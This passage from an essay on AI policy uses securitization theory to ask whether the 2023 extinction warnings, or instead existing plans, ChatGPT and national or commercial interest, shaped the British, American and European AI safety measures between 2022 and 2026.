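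By contrast, the British institute's directors, Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham about AI on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They saw no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

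Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. He said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact when Britain hosts their summit in 2027. The institute, which began as an audience for warnings about AI, was now persuading a prime minister. This is another case of positional duality, and it is easier to see than in Hogarth's taskforce because the directors were speaking for an institution.

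The letter does not prove that officials had accepted the extinction statement. They warned of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which is much milder than "extinction", and they relied on developments in 2026, three years after the statement. But without the institute, Burnham would have had to rely more on companies and campaigners for such a warning.

The AI safety institutes set up under Sunak and Biden have outlasted both leaders' time in office, though not in the same form. Biden's institute even survived the revocation of the order that had given NIST much of its AI work. Both institutes were cheap, and later leaders could change their purpose without closing them.

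### The four questions for government agencies

AI stayed within ordinary politics. Agencies published drafts, invited criticism and competed for money like other parts of government. The main exception is classified testing, which has grown.

British officials accepted loss of control as a possibility worth investigating. By 2026 the directors of their institute thought it serious enough to warn the prime minister, but in the published extracts they did not call it existential. NIST's guidance did not address the question, and CAISI's mission gives its staff little reason to consider it.

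The agencies accepted testing and research, which the March letter and Altman had both requested. Imposing a pause or a licensing system was outside their mandates.

Neither institute gained the power to demand a model from a company or keep one off the market. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls unrelated to CAISI's voluntary tests.

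## Could the policies have come without anyone being persuaded?

Britain's AI Safety Institute, Biden's reporting rules and Europe's rules for the largest models all came after the first warnings of 2023, but the order alone does not show that the warnings caused them. If the warnings worked by persuading an audience, policy should have changed direction soon after the people in charge heard them, and the new measures should address the danger the warnings described. Governments may instead have been carrying out existing plans, reacting to ChatGPT, or pursuing money and national advantage, none of which requires a persuaded audience. In 2008, Balzacq raised the more basic possibility that officials turn an issue into a security matter through the tools they use every day, without anyone's explicit agreement.

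### Plans that came first

The most forceful American measure on AI in 2022 and 2023 came before the warnings, and before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and of the machines for making them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The rules took effect within two weeks, and the department invited comments only afterwards. The department's stated reasons were China's military modernization and surveillance of its own people.

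Other policy work was also under way before the warnings. American states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized*. Work on the NIST framework and the AI Act had begun years earlier, and Britain had announced its taskforce before either open letter. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, British ministers had already written that they took seriously the long-term risk of an artificial general intelligence whose goals did not match people's.

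If governments were simply following these plans, their policies in late 2023 should resemble the earlier ones, and many do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, points out that in their AI white paper of March 2023, British ministers were unwilling to give regulators new legal powers. They were still unwilling in October. In Washington, the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and much of Biden's order a year later covered the same subjects, including discrimination and privacy. Thirteen days before that order, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, again because of China.

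The explanation is weaker where policy turned to a new subject. *Looking through a policy window*, a review of 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, found little attention to events or evidence that stressed social and ethical concerns. The AI Now Institute's history of British AI policy since 2010 begins a new period in 2023 with a "pivot to 'AI safety'". The institute is sceptical of that pivot, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the break. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, also found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. Existing plans explain much of what governments did in 2023 and nearly everything they declined to do, but they don't explain why the British taskforce turned from sovereign capability to safety, or why a summit discussed losing control of AI.

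The chip controls also had an audience, since somebody had probably persuaded officials about China before October 2022. Goddard and Krebs, two American political scientists, note that some foreign-policy thinkers had long insisted that conflict with China was inevitable, but that the idea caught on only recently. They add that language alone cannot explain the change. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the government to keep American chipmaking two generations ahead of China's.

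### ChatGPT without the open letters

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. Such events are often disasters, but *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the term to the release of ChatGPT. The paper also calls the release a "media event", meaning a carefully staged public occasion. That label seems wrong, because OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a "research preview" with little ceremony.

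If ChatGPT alone was enough to bring about the policies, we would expect attention to AI to have risen before the March letter, and in many countries at once. We would also expect politicians to have worried mainly about what chatbots could visibly do, such as help people cheat or commit fraud.

Much of this happened. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Two people also labeled 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from each period. The share that presented AI itself as the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds, largely because more of them described specific abuses such as fraud.

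Politicians reacted as well. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023. Only 14 became law, and they dealt with matters such as police use of AI, profiling and fake political advertisements, which legislators could address without any warning about extinction.

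However, neither before-and-after comparison can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the open letters. The news articles run to 31 May 2023, so they include coverage of the March letter, Altman's testimony and the first two days of the extinction statement. Warning language was up to three times as common in the second period, as one would expect when hundreds of experts issue warnings. The local officials answered their second survey in the weeks around the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out other influences, and Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes they found. A separate count for December 2022 to mid-March 2023, before the March letter, would be more useful.

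The content of policy is better evidence. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, found that debate about AI rose steeply in four legislatures after ChatGPT's release. American politicians stressed defence, Singapore's the economy and the EU's ethics, while the Swiss said little. Politicians had plenty of room to decide what the same event meant. ChatGPT wrote passable essays and invented facts, which gave governments reasons to worry about cheating and disinformation. It gave them no obvious reason to study whether AI could escape human control, so somebody had to make that connection for them.

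On the other hand, the warnings would probably have achieved little without ChatGPT. Bareis and colleagues recall that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, but no prime minister held a summit in response. The claim was much the same in 2023, but by then millions of people had used ChatGPT, which seemed to understand them. That is probably why leaders were listening, though the warnings explain why some of them then talked about extinction.

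ChatGPT alone may explain the public's alarm. Americans were no more worried about extinction in November 2023 than in early April, so most of their worry predated Altman's testimony and the extinction statement.

### Investment, prestige and the race with China

A more cynical explanation is that leaders and companies used the warnings to get what they already wanted. Floyd calls a securitization *agent-benefiting* when it mainly serves whoever makes the claim rather than whoever they promise to protect. If that happened in 2023, we would expect governments to have chosen measures that brought investment or status and avoided those that would cost companies a lot of money. We would also expect companies to have welcomed rules for future systems and resisted rules for the products they were selling.

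Governments behaved much as this explanation predicts, and none of them tried a pause. British ministers had wanted the country to be an AI "superpower" for years. The AI Now Institute explains that this was difficult because Britain had only 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, belonged to Google. Britain could hardly lead in building AI, but it could lead in testing it at modest cost. In his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", Ian Hogarth, who later ran the taskforce, predicted an AI arms race and asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back.

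The best evidence about companies is a paper that OpenAI sent European officials in September 2022, before the warnings, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME published the paper in June 2023. A month earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency that, by his own account, the models of 2023 did not need. OpenAI had therefore publicly supported strict rules for products it had not yet built, after privately opposing them for one it sold.

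Critics think Silicon Valley influenced policy. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites a September 2023 *Politico* report on how Silicon Valley "doomers" were influencing Sunak's plans. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that the release of ChatGPT helped large technology companies gain power over policy.

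But companies with similar interests behaved differently. Meta competed with OpenAI and Google, and its chief AI scientist dismissed the fear of extinction. Some of those who issued warnings also had little to gain. Hinton gave up a post at Google to speak freely, and the Future of Life Institute asked the laboratories to stop their most valuable work. When California's legislature passed a binding law on future models in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Any support companies had for rules about future dangers was apparently strongest when someone else would have to write those rules later.

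By April 2026, AI companies were assuring the public that AI was no existential threat, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). This suggests that alarm was not reliably good for business, though it could still have been useful to the companies in 2023.

National advantage also does little to explain why Sunak invited China to Bletchley despite objections from members of his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. A leader who wanted only an edge over China, or a week of easy publicity, would not have invited it. The invitation makes more sense if he thought both countries shared the danger.

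Interest and persuasion can also work together. In Balzacq's account, a speaker persuades an audience partly by appealing to its needs and interests, so Sunak could have both believed the warning and enjoyed the prestige. The two explanations conflict only if he would have done the same without believing any of it.

Goddard and Krebs mention another possibility, *rhetorical coercion*, in which a claim works by silencing opponents. A minister who privately thought the extinction statement absurd might still have found it hard to tell reporters that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories were all wrong. The statement would then have affected policy without persuading the minister.

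### Can policy tools replace an audience?

Balzacq (2008), in *The Policy Tools of Securitization*, argued that securitization can occur "without the assent of an identifiable audience". He advised researchers to study the instruments officials use rather than how leaders talk about threats. He himself studied the exchange of information within the EU to fight terrorism. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, he found that connecting the databases involved extended the reach of the security field, and that some of the people who worked with them became, in effect, security professionals. A routine search can mark someone as a potential threat even if no politician has made a speech about them.

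Salter replied that the people who must approve a tool are a backstage audience. This reply relied on Goffman's point that even powerful people have to make clear to others what they want done. Goffman's point is true, but people can understand an instruction without accepting it, and a clerk who carries out an order may have had no chance to refuse.

A later European example partly supports both of them. The EU set up Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015 police have been able to search it in investigations of terrorism and other serious crimes. The searches attract little public attention, as Balzacq would expect. But the change needed a law, which the European Parliament and the Council passed in 2013, so it had an easily identified audience that could have rejected it.

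American AI policy is a similar mixture. Biden's order relied on older laws that let him demand information from companies but not create a licensing agency, so those laws limited his policy regardless of what anyone believed about the danger.

Yet government lawyers had to agree that the old powers extended that far, because the Justice Department reviews executive orders before a president signs them. These lawyers were a backstage audience of the kind Salter described, but what they had to accept was a reading of a statute, which they could do without any opinion about extinction.

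Balzacq's argument better explains how security measures spread than how they begin. The Defense Production Act had been in force for 73 years when Biden applied it to AI, so its existence cannot explain why he did so in 2023. The argument explains more about June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Officials already had these controls and could use them without a vote or a public argument that the models endangered humanity.

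### Reading acceptance off the policy

Researchers can easily argue in a circle about whether a government was persuaded. They might infer that it accepted the warning from the fact that it founded a safety institute, then cite that acceptance to explain why it founded the institute. Floyd's objection to treating new policies as proof of securitization applies here too.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by establishing acceptance from evidence other than the policy, preferably from before it. A test that infers acceptance from the policy cannot detect cases where one occurred without the other, as sometimes happened. Schumer spoke of existential risk from AI, but Congress passed no law to reduce it. Trump called the fear a hoax, but his administration forced a company to withdraw two models.

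Independent evidence is hard to find when persuasion happens in private. What Matt Clifford told Sunak may have mattered more than either open letter, but only the letters are online, so anyone who works from public texts will tend to overrate them.

Another problem is that speakers and listeners were often the same people. Hogarth's appointment changed policy, for example, but he was already worried about advanced AI. Whoever chose him may have been persuaded, but may equally have chosen him for his experience as an investor.

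### What would settle it

Dated internal documents would be the most helpful evidence. If a plan for an AI safety summit dated from February 2023, neither open letter could have prompted it. A June memo citing the extinction statement as a reason to redirect the taskforce would support the audience account, while one about hosting the summit before Brussels could would support the prestige explanation. Historians will have to wait for most of these documents. British government files normally open after about 20 years, and Biden's confidential exchanges with his advisers can stay closed until January 2037.

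Interviews can begin sooner, but people misremember dates and exaggerate their own influence. It would help to ask officials what they were planning before they heard the warnings, and to check their answers against diaries and emails. Floyd would combine interviews with an analysis of what changed, and then look for the reasons the actors themselves gave.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a more direct method. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. The emails contained a story, expert information or background on the organization, and the researchers compared how legislators responded to each. Because the researchers chose what to send, they did not have to infer its influence from later laws. But the experiment measured engagement rather than belief, and researchers could not run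 a similar one on prime ministers.

For national leaders, comparing countries is the best substitute. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites a study by Curley and Herington of avian flu in Vietnam and Indonesia. Attempts to securitize the disease succeeded in Vietnam, where a centralized state could spread its message with little resistance. In Indonesia, decentralized administration frustrated the efforts of leaders in Jakarta.

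Britain and France allow a similar comparison for AI. ChatGPT reached both countries at the same time, and both already had AI strategies aimed at growth. Altman met Macron in Paris and Sunak in London in the same week of May 2023, and both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration.

While Sunak put Hogarth in charge of safety research, the French government appointed an AI commission that September whose members included LeCun and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. The commission called for heavy public investment and urged people to stop demonizing AI. Meanwhile, France fought the European rules for foundation models.

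Britain and France both had ChatGPT and earlier growth plans, so neither can explain the difference between them. The two leaderships listened to different experts, which supports the audience account. But ministers may have picked the experts who suited their interests. France had Mistral, a company that stood to lose from regulation, whereas Britain's leading laboratory, whose head had signed the extinction statement, belonged to Google. France would also be bound by an EU law then under negotiation, while Britain had left the EU and was looking for a role.

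The timing of French officials' doubts could help identify their cause. Mistral's founders set up the company in late April 2023, about five weeks after the March letter. If officials were already dismissing the warnings during those five weeks, their choice of experts is the more likely cause. Commercial interest is more likely if their doubts began only when Mistral started lobbying.
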